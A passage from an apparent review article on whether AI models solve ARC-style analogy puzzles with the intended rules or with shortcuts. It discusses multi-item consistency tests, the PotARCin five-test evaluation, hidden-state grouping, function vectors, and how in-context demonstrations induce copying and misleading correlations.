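All three did much worse on rules they had not been trained on. The transformer's result is striking because its text encoding represents a progression in size as just a number that goes up in equal steps.

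It could have scored 47% on the new rule without working out the progression half the time. For matrices with one shape in the centre of each panel, the transformer got 96.9% of the pieces of its answers right but chose the correct option only 45.3% of the time. Li explains that the options often differ in just one or two pieces. If the eight options combine two values for each of three properties, a solver that gets two properties right and guesses the third will be right half the time. Some progressions, such as 1, 2, 3, also fit the arithmetic rule, which would help a model that had practised arithmetic.

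Li concludes that the models rely on memorized patterns more than on general reasoning. The results support the narrower claim that the models learned particular rules and not a way to work out new ones. A model can apply arithmetic as intended without having learned progression, so failing on the new rule doesn't show that it used shortcuts on the old ones. Differences in difficulty between the rules may also account for part of the gap. The right comparison for the 47% is the score of a model trained on all four rules and given the same progression test.

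## Testing one rule many times and in different ways

A shortcut that gives the right answer on one puzzle may fail on the next, so researchers can learn more by giving a model many puzzles that use the same rule, or by asking it to use the rule for something other than completing a grid.

### Why one test item is weak evidence

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the intended relation on a share p of all the items a task could contain. If the k test items are independent draws, the probability that the shortcut gets every one right is

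P(all k correct) = pᵏ

When o3 stated an unintended rule for a ConceptARC item in text form, its output grid was correct 55% of the time, so 0.55 is a reasonable value for p. The last column below is calculated by assuming that the solver was equally likely to be using the shortcut or the intended relation before the test, and that it applies either one without error.

| Test items | Shortcut gets all of them right | Odds for the intended relation if all are correct |
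|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 16.6% | 6 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 395 to 1 |

These numbers apply to a shortcut that fails on 45% of the items. An average agreement of 55% could also come from a mixture of shortcuts. If half of all shortcuts agreed with the intended relation on every item and the other half on only 10%, the average would still be 55%, but no number of items would expose the first half. Claude's density rule for stacked shapes, for example, was right on every test grid in its task.

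More items help only if the two rules give different answers on some of them. In the invented puzzle where the topmost object turns grey, a program that always put the lowest colour number on top could produce a thousand items, and a model using the lowest-number rule would still answer every one correctly.

The original ConceptARC has three test items per task, enough to give some indication of whether a system's correct answers cluster by task. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a recurrent reasoning system with two guesses per item solved 374 of the 480 items (77.9%), but solved all three items in only 95 of the 160 tasks (59.4%). If success on each item were independent, the system would have solved every item in about 76 tasks and none in about two, but it solved none in 13. It tended to succeed or fail on whole tasks, as one would expect if it either found a good rule or didn't. In the other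 52 tasks it solved one or two items, which could mean a shortcut or an occasional slip. The system could also have used the tasks' names and grouping as a shortcut, but it again solved 374 items after the researchers hid that information.

### Ten test items for each task

Mondorf and colleagues built a generator that makes tasks by combining a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action. One layout has a yellow frame and scattered red cells. Selecting the cells inside the frame and turning them green makes an "inside and outside" task. Selecting the objects above a reference object makes an "above and below" task.

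Each task is a program, so it can produce as many grids as the researchers need. The team made 1,600 tasks with three demonstrations and ten test items each, and gave them as text to eight open-weight models. Qwen3.5-27B did best:

| Result for Qwen3.5-27B | Observed | If every item were an independent draw |
|---|---|---|
| Items solved | 63.48% | 63.48% |
| Tasks with at least one item solved | 93.21% | over 99.9% |
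| Tasks with all ten items solved | 23.17% | 1.1% |

The model's successes cluster by task. It solved every item on 23% of the tasks and none on 7%, and both figures are far higher than they would be if success on each item were independent. On the remaining 70%, it solved only some of the items.

Shortcuts would produce such mixed results, but so would slips in execution. Suppose a model finds the intended relation on a share s of the tasks, applies it correctly to each item with probability q, and never gets all ten right in any other way. Then

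share of tasks fully solved = s × q¹⁰

For Qwen3.5-27B, the left side is 23.17%, so each value of q implies a value of s. The last column shows how well the model must have done on all the other tasks to reach 63.48% overall.

| Items correct when the model has the intended relation (q) | Tasks where it has the relation (s) | Accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 51% |
| 96% | 35% | 46% |
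| 90% | 66% | 11% |

The middle row sets q to o3's success rate when it stated the intended rule from text. If Qwen3.5-27B has the same success rate, it got nearly half the items right on tasks where it lacked the intended relation, and shortcuts would be a natural explanation. If q is 90%, few correct answers would be left for shortcuts to explain. Nobody has measured q for this model, so the all-ten figure alone doesn't measure its use of shortcuts.

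The formula also assumes that the model uses the same rule for all ten items, but the model answered each item in a separate response and had to work out the rule each time. It may have found the intended relation in some responses and a shortcut in others, just as the type of rule o3 stated for an item could change between runs. The team also counted a response as wrong if it reached the length limit before finishing.

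Faulty tasks probably explain few of the models' failures. A reviewer found inconsistent or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the tasks. The team corrected these, and a second review accepted all but four of the 1,600 tasks. Between them, the models solved all ten items on 68.88% of the tasks, so most tasks were solvable from their demonstrations.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.67% on the original ConceptARC, much higher than on the new tasks, even though Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder. The model may have seen the original tasks in training. Differences in design also matter. On counting tasks, its accuracy was 91% on the original set and 33% on the new one, but the original tasks usually require a separate bar that shows the count, while the new ones require the bar to be drawn over the existing grid.

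Researchers have applied the same all-or-nothing standard to questions with images, but in mathematics and science rather than analogies. *DynaMath* (2024) tested models on ten variants of each problem. The best model averaged 64.8%, and every model's score fell considerably when a problem counted only if the model solved all ten variants. *Sci-Rho* (2026) uses the same measure with ten versions of each of 606 science and mathematics problems. A model can fail a problem by misreading a single image, so low scores on this measure are even harder to interpret as a sign of shortcuts.

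### More examples for a small vision model

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC from scratch on the new tasks. VARC, from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), is a network with about 18 million parameters. It treats a grid as a picture cut into small patches and learns a separate list of numbers to represent each task's rule. They trained it on the three demonstrations from every task, then gave it the ten test grids.

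| Training examples per task | Items solved | Tasks with all ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.59% | 2% |
| 24 | 77.4% | 58.3% |

The test items were the same both times. With 24 examples, VARC fully solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3.5-27B, although Qwen had only three demonstrations per task. If VARC had an independent 77.4% chance of getting each item right, it would have fully solved only 7.7% of tasks, so it seems to have learned many of the rules well enough to apply them consistently.

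The team ran this experiment because three examples might have led VARC to learn partial rules or shortcuts. The result fits that idea, since a coincidence that holds in three examples is unlikely to hold in 24. But extra examples also give a network more training in drawing the output, which would raise its scores even if it had never used a shortcut. A better test would compare VARC's results after training on each of two sets of 24 examples, one that preserves a known coincidence and one that breaks it. If VARC did well only after training on the second set, the extra training alone could not explain the improvement. The result also doesn't show what 24 demonstrations in a prompt would do for a language model, because VARC learned by changing its weights.

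### Five uses of one rule

If someone can define a haiku correctly, we usually assume that they can also recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain when this assumption is safe. Let F be the set of ways people might interpret a concept, including mistaken ones, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions for which f\* is the only interpretation in F that gets every answer right. A short exam works for people because their misunderstandings are few and predictable. A model may have an interpretation outside F, in which case it can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

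Mancoridis and colleagues used text to test seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of requests to write an example and about 40% of requests to edit one. They also misclassified roughly 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

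In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues adapted this approach to ARC puzzles in text form. Besides the program-writing test described earlier, they gave each model four other tasks for applying the rule, each in a fresh prompt with the same demonstrations. A program that implemented the intended rule graded the answers. The last column below shows how a solver using the lowest-number rule would do if the intended rule were to turn the topmost object grey.

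| Test | What the model has to do | Result for the lowest-number rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program for the rule | Fails on some of the generated grids |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes | Fails if a valid pair contradicts it or a wrong pair fits it |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Passes if the lowest number is on top |
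| Editing | Repair a wrong pair without changing too much | Passes if the lowest number ends up on top |
| Inversion | Find an input that would lead to a given output | Nearly always passes |

In the inversion test, the solver might see an output with a grey object above a cyan one (colour 8). If it recolours the grey object with any colour numbered below 8, the topmost rule will also turn that object grey. Such shortcuts may be one reason all five models did best on inversion. Inversion also requires only one correct grid, whereas a program has to work on hundreds. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often gave the simplest possible answers in the generation and inversion tests, which makes both tests less likely to expose a shortcut.

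For the classification test, the team made wrong pairs in five ways. The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4 accepted them as valid, first on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and then on a new set called P-ARC.

| Source of the wrong pair | Accepted, public tasks | Accepted, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that a person made | 8.2% | 47.2% |
| The output of the correct program with a piece removed | 2.3% | 0% |
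| A valid pair with one patch of cells recoloured | 6.5% | 0% |
| A pair from a different task with a similar rule | 3.2% | 0% |
| An input with the output of another pair from the same task | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The team used a method from *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) to find tasks with similar rules. The method represents each task's rule as a list of numbers. The P-ARC rates for recoloured pairs and pairs from other tasks are imprecise because they are based on only 14 and 42 pairs, respectively.

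P-ARC has 50 handmade tasks that no model could have seen in training. The team kept only tasks that at least one member other than the task's author could solve, but did not run a formal human study. Beger and colleagues estimate that the tasks are between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

Each model attempted every task twice. The fourth column gives the product of each model's success rates on the five tests with the public tasks, which is the share it would pass on all five if the results were independent.

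| Model | Correct grid, public tasks | All five tests, public tasks | Product of the five rates | Correct grid, P-ARC | All five tests, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |

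On the public tasks, the models lost 25 to 52 points when they had to pass all five tests. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct grids but passed all five tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 data, so the P-ARC scores may be low partly because memorized answers no longer help. But the new tasks are probably also harder, and the results don't separate the two causes.

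### How errors add up

Much of the drop comes from multiplying success rates. A model that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. All the models did better than the product of their success rates, because a task that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that the models use a rule inconsistently.

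Five ordinary test items could have produced a similar drop. If GPT-5.4 completed five independent grids at its usual accuracy of 84.2%, it would get all of them right 42% of the time, slightly less often than it passed the five tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro would get all five grids right 56% of the time, and it passed the five tests 58% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 would get all five grids right 52% of the time but passed the five tests only 38% of the time, mainly because it was much weaker at writing programs and classifying pairs than at completing grids. Real test items from one task would not be independent, so the true figures for five grids are probably higher than these estimates.

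Beger and colleagues compared running different tests with repeating the same test. They took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and repeated each test ten times. Running the five tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single test five times did so in 20.2%. They conclude that variety finds more failures than repetition. The difference is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5 points, and it nearly disappears when one of the five, the generation test, is excluded (15.0% versus 14.4%).

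The team also gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the tests for the same 20 tasks. It failed at least one version on 15 tasks and passed 70% of the versions overall. But in the repeated trials, where the puzzles stayed the same, it had failed about a quarter of the time on tasks it had already passed, so new grids may account for only a small part of the 30% failure rate. The comparison is rough because the model kept its original program in the second experiment. Even 10,000 additional grids never changed whether one of those programs passed.

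### Contradicting a correct program

Beger and colleagues also used the programs to check whether a model's answers followed its own stated rule. They selected cases where the program was correct on the original demonstrations and test items, then compared it with the model's answers in the classification, generation and inversion tests. On the public tasks, the program agreed with 99.1% of the correct answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. They take this as evidence that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly.

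The 21.1% is less surprising than it looks. A correct program and the official program usually give the same output, so an answer that the official program marks wrong will almost automatically disagree with the model's program as well. A better measure is how often a contradiction occurred among all the answers. The published counts imply these rates, pooled across the five models:

| Test | Wrong answers that contradict the model's program, public tasks | Same, P-ARC |
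|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| Constrained generation | 10.1% | 28.9% |
| Inversion | 4.9% | 23.4% |

Contradictions were therefore uncommon on the public tasks and much more common on P-ARC, although the P-ARC figures for generation and inversion are based on only 128 answers each. These contradictions are harder to attribute to a poor understanding of the puzzle, because the model had written a working program for it. However, the model was not shown that program during the other tests. It may have inferred a different rule the second time, or used no rule and judged the pairs by resemblance. It could also have known the rule and made a mistake in applying it. Giving the model its own program along with the pairs would show how many contradictions remain when it doesn't have to infer the rule.

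### Wrong pairs that fit another rule

A model can have good reason to reject the official rule, because the demonstrations may support another rule equally well. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* gives an example in which extended blue lines turn red boxes blue. The demonstrations don't show whether a line has to pass through a box or only touch it, and VARC's two guesses each followed a different rule. If a benchmark's official rule were the first, a pair that followed the second would count as wrong.

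Beger and colleagues acknowledge this problem for classification. They say the test measures agreement with the intended rule, not whether any other consistent rule exists. The program-writing, generation and editing tests have the same problem, because a model can lose marks for using a reasonable alternative rule.

Which grids a rule should cover is also uncertain. In one ARC task, each row of a 3×3 grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. An existing generator extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The extension fits the demonstrations, but a solver has little reason to expect it. When Beger and colleagues scored the models' programs on that generator's broader versions of the tasks, accuracy fell to about 3%. Their main results use examples closer to the originals.

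Evidence from people suggests that wrong answers rarely match an alternative rule that fits every demonstration. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied H-ARC, a collection of answers from over 1,700 people who attempted ARC tasks shown as coloured grids. The team had a language model edit a few lines of each task's correct program, and kept only the programs that exactly reproduced a person's wrong answer. They found such programs for about half of the errors they considered. Of these, 1.7% matched a rule that fit every demonstration, while 20.9% matched a rule that fit some of them.

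PotARCin takes its human errors on the public tasks from the same collection, and the five models accepted between 8% and 31% of them. Alternative rules probably explain only a small part of this acceptance. But LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs close to the correct one, so they could have missed rules based on a completely different idea. People who see colours also have no reason to invent the number rules that a text encoding makes available.

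A system that writes programs offers weaker evidence. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had DeepSeek V3.2 write up to five candidate programs per task from text. Picking the candidates that best fitted the demonstrations scored about 95% as high as a perfect choice among them would have. So when one candidate was correct, a wrong one that fitted the demonstrations was seldom chosen instead. But most failures came from tasks with no correct candidate, and the 95% figure doesn't show how often the wrong programs on those tasks fitted the demonstrations.

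The objection is stronger for P-ARC, where the models accepted 47% to 71% of the human-made errors. Some of these errors came from failed attempts to solve the puzzles, and the task authors designed the others. These outputs may contain small mistakes that are easy to miss, or they may follow sensible alternative rules. Asking people who don't know the intended rule to judge the same pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

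Designers can also remove ambiguities before testing. *ARCANA* (2026) adds or changes examples until every alternative rule its designers can think of conflicts with at least one. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) automates a similar check by testing whether each generated task distinguishes its rule from a set of competing rules. It also rejects tasks that simple cropping can solve. As a result, only 0.1% of its smaller outputs are pieces cut from the input, compared with 23.7% in ARC's training set. However, filtering out every puzzle that a simple rule can solve also removes those in which the simple rule is the intended one.

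## What models' internal representations encode

Besides the rules, programs and answers a model writes, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while producing them and check whether puzzles with the same relation lead to similar numbers. If they do, the model encodes some information about the relation, although it may not use that information when it answers.

### Hidden states and the distances between them

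A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that combines information about that token and the ones before it. If two puzzles lead to similar hidden states, the model is treating them as alike in some respect. A common measure is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists a and b and ignores their lengths:

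d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Mondorf and colleagues turned these distances into a score called the separation probability. It is the chance that a reference puzzle is closer to a puzzle with the same label than to one with a different label, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

For example, say the reference puzzle recolours an object. Two other recolouring puzzles lie at distances 0.2 and 0.5 from it, and three puzzles that move an object lie at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Pairing each recolouring puzzle with each moving puzzle gives six comparisons. The recolouring puzzle is closer to the reference in five, so the score is 83%.

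### Grouping by action

The team applied this score to its 1,600 generated ARC-style tasks, which the language models received as text. It recorded the hidden state at the last bracket of the third demonstration, after the model had processed all the demonstrations but before it received the test grid or began to reason. The team did this with eight different sets of demonstrations for each task and averaged the results.

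In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks group mainly by layout. Grouping by action rises from 61.6% at the start to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39. The table compares the four labels at that layer. For VARC, the small vision network, the scores use its learned task representations instead of hidden states.

| Label | Example | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Turn the selected cells green | 73.4% | 86.2% |
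| Concept | Inside and outside | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | A frame with scattered cells | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | The cells inside the frame | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Tasks with the same action might simply look alike, so a control comparison used only pairs of tasks with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, Qwen3.5-27B's peak fell only to 71.6%. Using 132 visual features in place of the hidden states gave 59.96% on the same comparisons.

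That list is a fairly weak baseline because it describes each grid separately and omits which cells changed. Some of the model's advantage could come from comparing input and output cell by cell, which shows that red cells turned green but not why those cells did. Tasks that share an action still group together across different scenes and rules, which is evidence that the model forms some abstractions. These abstractions match the benchmark's 16 concepts less well. Some of the concept score may also come from overlap between the labels, since half of the concepts, such as "move to boundary", are actions.

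### Why the grouping says little about shortcuts

The rules "turn the topmost object grey" and "turn the object with the lowest number grey" have the same action but different selectors. A model following either one could still classify the puzzle as a recolouring task. Many of the shortcuts in models' stated rules apply the right action to an object chosen for the wrong reason. The selector score would therefore be more relevant than the action score, and it is the lowest of the four scores.

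The information may still be present when the selector score is low. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a few of them could determine which object the model picks while barely affecting the overall distance. VARC's results suggest something like this. In a two-dimensional map of its task representations, tasks that expand objects form one cluster, and within that cluster, tasks that expand them inside a region are separate from tasks that expand them outside it.

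Averaging over eight sets of demonstrations also makes shortcuts harder to find. A coincidence such as "the topmost object has the lowest number" may hold in one set but not the others, so averaging weakens any trace of it. When the model solves a puzzle, it is given only one set. Comparing single sets with and without a known coincidence would be more informative.

These models reason at length before they answer, so a hidden state recorded before the reasoning starts may differ from the one that shapes the answer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko et al., 2026) found that the model QwQ-32B refined its representations of actions while reasoning about planning problems written in text.

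Stronger grouping by action doesn't necessarily go with better answers. The peak action score was 69.7% for Qwen3.5-9B and 68.4% for Gemma-4-31B, yet Gemma solved 58% of the test items and Qwen3.5-9B only 33%. Scores from different models are only roughly comparable, but a model can evidently group tasks by action and still fail many of them. Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and they did not change any hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

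### Analogies as vector arithmetic

A relation can also appear as a direction. If the step from A to B is the same as the step from C to D, then

B − A + C ≈ D

where each letter stands for the list of numbers that represents an item. With words, "queen" minus "king" plus "man" should land near "woman". In a retrieval test, a program computes B − A + C and ranks all the candidates by how close they are to the result.

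In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) ran this test on words and pictures. Their dataset, VisLingA, takes 15,455 analogies from an older collection of word analogies and adds about five to ten images for each of the 746 concepts. They get the picture version of "king" by averaging the representations of several images of kings. Every text model placed the right answer among the top ten candidates more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time.

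Ten random guesses out of 746 would include the answer only 1.3% of the time, so the vision models may still have captured some of the relations. Many of the other relations aren't visible, which Gideoni and colleagues give as the likely reason for the gap. One analogy is Paris : France :: London : UK, and no photograph of Paris shows that it is a capital. The analogies also come from a collection built for words, which favours text. The result shows that pictures and words contain different information, but not that vision models miss visible relations, such as one object being above another.

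Vision models did better on a test of such visible relations. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, gave ARC grids as images to DINOv3 and MAE, two vision networks trained on images without text. For each demonstration, they subtracted the input grid's representation from the output grid's. They then checked whether this difference was closer to the average difference for its own task than to the average for any other of the 794 tasks.

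| Representation | Correct task identified |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 87.2% |
| MAE | 86.9% |
| Raw pixels | 43.9% |
| Untrained network | 38.3% |
| Chance | 0.13% |

Colour explains part of this. When the researchers recoloured every example at random, so that colour gave no clue to the task, DINOv3 and MAE scored between 75.5% and 77.5%. Other surface clues remained, such as a change in grid size that only a few tasks share. But the differences also depended on how the cells were arranged. Shuffling the cells of the correct output changed the direction of the differences by 15 to 19 degrees, compared with at most about 7 degrees for raw pixels and untrained networks.

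Subtraction suits ARC because the input and output usually show much the same scene, and whatever they share cancels out. Photographs of Paris and France have no such common background, so the two results are compatible. Haim and McNamee's result suggests that a lack of visual information about the transformation is not the main reason for shortcuts on ARC images. But their networks contain no language model, so it is unclear how much of this information a multimodal model would pass to the part that writes the answer.

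Gideoni and colleagues show that such information can get lost. They trained versions of the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5-7B without paired examples of certain everyday things, such as zebras and umbrellas. The vision and language parts could recognize these things separately, but the combined model named them in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data.

However, it is doubtful that this mismatch between vision and language explains failures on visual analogies. Across 37 LLaVA models, those whose vision and language parts agreed more closely about which items are similar did better on four tests of simple visual failures. But this agreement had close to zero correlation with performance on Bongard problems, in which the solver must find what distinguishes two sets of shapes.

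### Similar objects and similar relations

A row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening, although matches and bananas look nothing alike. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard measures of image similarity detect this kind of resemblance. For each of 1,000 query images, each measure selected the most similar image from a collection of about 28,000. GPT-4o then rated how well the two images shared an underlying logic, on a scale from 0 to 10.

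LPIPS, which compares low-level visual features, scored 4.56. DINO, trained on images alone, scored 5.14, and CLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 5.91. The team's own measure, relsim, scored 6.77. It uses a vision-language model that the team trained to match images with captions that leave out the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". People also preferred relsim's matches to each competitor's, choosing them in 42.5% to 60.7% of comparisons, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties.

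Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the standard measures capture attributes such as colour, shape and object type but miss relations. The gaps between these measures and relsim are modest for such a strong conclusion. Images of the same kind of object often also share a relation, which would raise the scores of measures based only on attributes. But fine-tuning CLIP and DINO on the same captions improved their scores without raising them to relsim's, so unsuitable training data doesn't fully explain the gaps.

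*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) found that four CLIP-based models averaged only 9% on visual analogies about spatial relations such as "on" and "under". The models seemed to represent colours better than positions.

If a model's visual part represents attributes more strongly than relations, the model should find attribute shortcuts more easily. This could help explain why GPT-5.2 often matched a scene with the wrong story even after naming the structure of each. It can't explain the number rules in models' answers to puzzles given as text. The explanation is also less convincing for models that can write code to read an image, since they can work around a weak visual representation.

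### Changing a representation

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) separates methods that analyse what hidden states contain from methods that alter them and measure the effect. Only the second kind can show that a representation influences the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) illustrates one such method, activation patching, with opposites in text. The intact prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "clean" for the model to pair. A corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which removes the relation. Researchers copy one component's activity from intact prompts into the corrupted one. If "dirty" becomes more probable, that component carries information about the relation.

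*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used this method with images. Each prompt contained four pictures, each with the names of two objects in it. The second object always had the same relation to the first, such as being above it. The model then saw a new picture with one object name and had to supply the other. The prompt contained no word for the relation, so the model had to infer it, as in an analogy.

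The team tested OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. It located the components with the largest effect, added up their average activity for each relation, and called the sum a function vector v. It then added v to the hidden state h of a prompt with no demonstrations:

h′ = h + v

This raised accuracy, so the vector influences the answer. Training the vectors further, with the model's weights unchanged, gave better results than putting demonstrations in the prompt. Weighted sums of the vectors also helped the model solve analogies with a single demonstration and an untrained relation, such as "above left".

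The demonstrations were a weak baseline, because these small models learned little from them. With four demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 26.8% of the time on the artificial pictures, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five objects other than the named one. The further training also used labelled examples, so the improved vectors may contain information the model did not have before.

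A vector can work without representing the intended relation. The artificial pictures place the named object near the centre, so the object above it is also near the top. A vector that makes the model name whatever is near the top would pass as a vector for "above". The team also used ordinary photographs, where this shortcut should be less reliable, but pictures with the named object off-centre would test for it directly.

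The same method could show whether a hidden state determines the choice between a shortcut and the intended relation, which none of these experiments were designed to measure. For the grey-object puzzle, researchers could record and average the hidden states for demonstrations that fit only the topmost rule, then do the same for demonstrations that fit only the lowest-number rule. They could then add the difference between the two averages to the hidden state for the ambiguous demonstrations. If that difference determines which rule the model uses, its answer should switch from one object to the other on test item B, where the two rules pick different objects.

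## How examples in the prompt change the answers

The demonstrations in a prompt can influence which rule a model uses. Varied demonstrations rule out shortcuts, because a rule that fits one of them by coincidence will probably fail on another. When the demonstrations are similar, the coincidental rule still fits, and the model is also more likely to copy an answer, a format or a surface feature. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary questions about images, and only a little from visual analogies.

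### A third demonstration that removes a shortcut

In this invented puzzle, encoded as text, each row of four cells is a whole grid, where 0 is the background and 5 is grey.

```
Demonstration 1    2 0 0 4  ->  5 0 0 4
Demonstration 2    0 2 0 3  ->  0 5 0 3
Test item          0 3 0 2  ->  ?
```

The intended relation is "turn the left object grey". Because the left object is red (2) in both examples, the shortcuts "turn the red object grey" and "turn the object with the lower number grey" also fit. On the test item, the intended relation gives 0 5 0 2, while both shortcuts give 0 3 0 5.

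Here are two possible third demonstrations:

```
Similar    2 0 3 0  ->  5 0 3 0
Varied     0 4 0 2  ->  0 5 0 2
```

| Rule | Demonstrations 1 and 2 | Similar third | Varied third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left object turns grey | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Red object turns grey | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Lower number turns grey | Fits | Fits | Fails |

The varied demonstration breaks the link between colour and position, so only the left-object rule is consistent with the examples. The similar demonstration doesn't rule out any of the possible rules, and adding ten more like it wouldn't change that.

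Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of the object that changes. The answer to all three demonstrations, including the similar third, is "red". The correct answer to the test item is "green", but a model that repeats the most common answer will output "red", and so will a model that uses the colour shortcut.

### Copying answers

Copying showed up early in research on multimodal models. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) tested models on ordinary image tasks rather than analogies and found that they relied mainly on the text in the demonstrations. When demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the test item, as in the common method RICES, the models did no better than a majority vote over the answers in the prompt. They also tended to copy the last demonstration's answer.

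A majority vote over the retrieved examples' answers can be quite accurate on ordinary questions, because similar images often have the same answer. If the test image shows a tennis match and the retrieved answers are "tennis", "tennis" and "badminton", the majority answer is correct, and choosing it doesn't require looking at the test image. On an ARC task, copying a whole output grid from an example would almost never work, but a model could copy the grid's size or colours, which are often correct. In a multiple-choice puzzle, it could copy an example's option letter.

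Models newer than those in the 2024 study also lean towards the more common answer in the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (2025), gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 eight examples of chest images classified into two categories. They varied the split between the categories from 1:7 to 7:1 and kept the test images the same. The models' answers shifted with the split. Across three datasets, two models and four uneven splits, accuracy was lower than with an even split in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 13 points.

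The way people choose demonstrations may therefore create shortcuts. Yanshu Li (2025) argues this for general vision-language tasks in *Unveiling and Mitigating Shortcuts in Multimodal In-Context Learning*. Li calls the inference from an image and a question to an answer a "task mapping", and argues that the usual selection methods can combine demonstrations whose mappings don't form a coherent whole. A task-aware selection method reduced shortcuts and made the models' reasoning more consistent.

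The argument seems to apply to analogies too, although Li did not test them. For the grey-object puzzle, a program that searches for demonstrations similar to one with a red object on the left will return more demonstrations with red objects on the left. Because the two features still occur together, these demonstrations cannot show whether the answer depends on the object being red or being on the left.

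Answer words can also reveal the task. *TACO* (Li et al., 2025) describes two ways to control this, using memes that a model must classify as hateful or not. One version adds the question "Is it hateful?" to make the task easier to infer. The other replaces the answers "yes" and "no" with "foo" and "bar", so the model has to learn from the demonstrations what the answers mean.

### Misleading links between features and answers

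Zhang and colleagues also tested the kind of coincidence found in the grey-object puzzle, again with ordinary image classification. In the demonstrations, each of the two categories always came from its own source or style of image, and the test images swapped them. For example, the demonstrations might show dogs in photographs and cats in drawings, while the test showed drawn dogs and photographed cats. A model that classified by style alone would get every test image wrong.

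The table gives accuracy by number of demonstrations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and images | None | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, coloured digits | 89.6% | 49.0% | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4, objects in different styles | 85.0% | 73.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4, wild animals | 80.0% | 86.0% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini, coloured digits | 46.9% | 64.1% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini, objects in different styles | 93.9% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
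| Gemini, wild animals | 92.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 93.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy on coloured digits fell by 41 points, to 49%, with two demonstrations. If it followed the misleading link on some images and kept its original accuracy on the rest, it followed the link on about 45% of all images. But guessing would also give 49%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model followed the link or guessed.

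Zhang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that misleading links can seriously harm in-context learning. Across all five image sets, two misleading demonstrations lowered accuracy in only four of the ten combinations of model and images. On the two medical sets, both models stayed between 47% and 65%. GPT-4 mostly recovered on the digits with eight demonstrations, even though all eight contained the same misleading link. The extra examples may have made the task clearer, which would offset some of the harm. The study compares these results with accuracy when no demonstrations are given, so it can't separate the two effects. That would require a comparison with the same number of demonstrations and no misleading link.

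In another experiment, where the demonstrations carried no misleading link to the answer, those from a different image source than the test items helped almost as much as those from the same source. Designers can probably vary the appearance of demonstrations quite freely, as long as no irrelevant feature repeatedly appears with the same answer.

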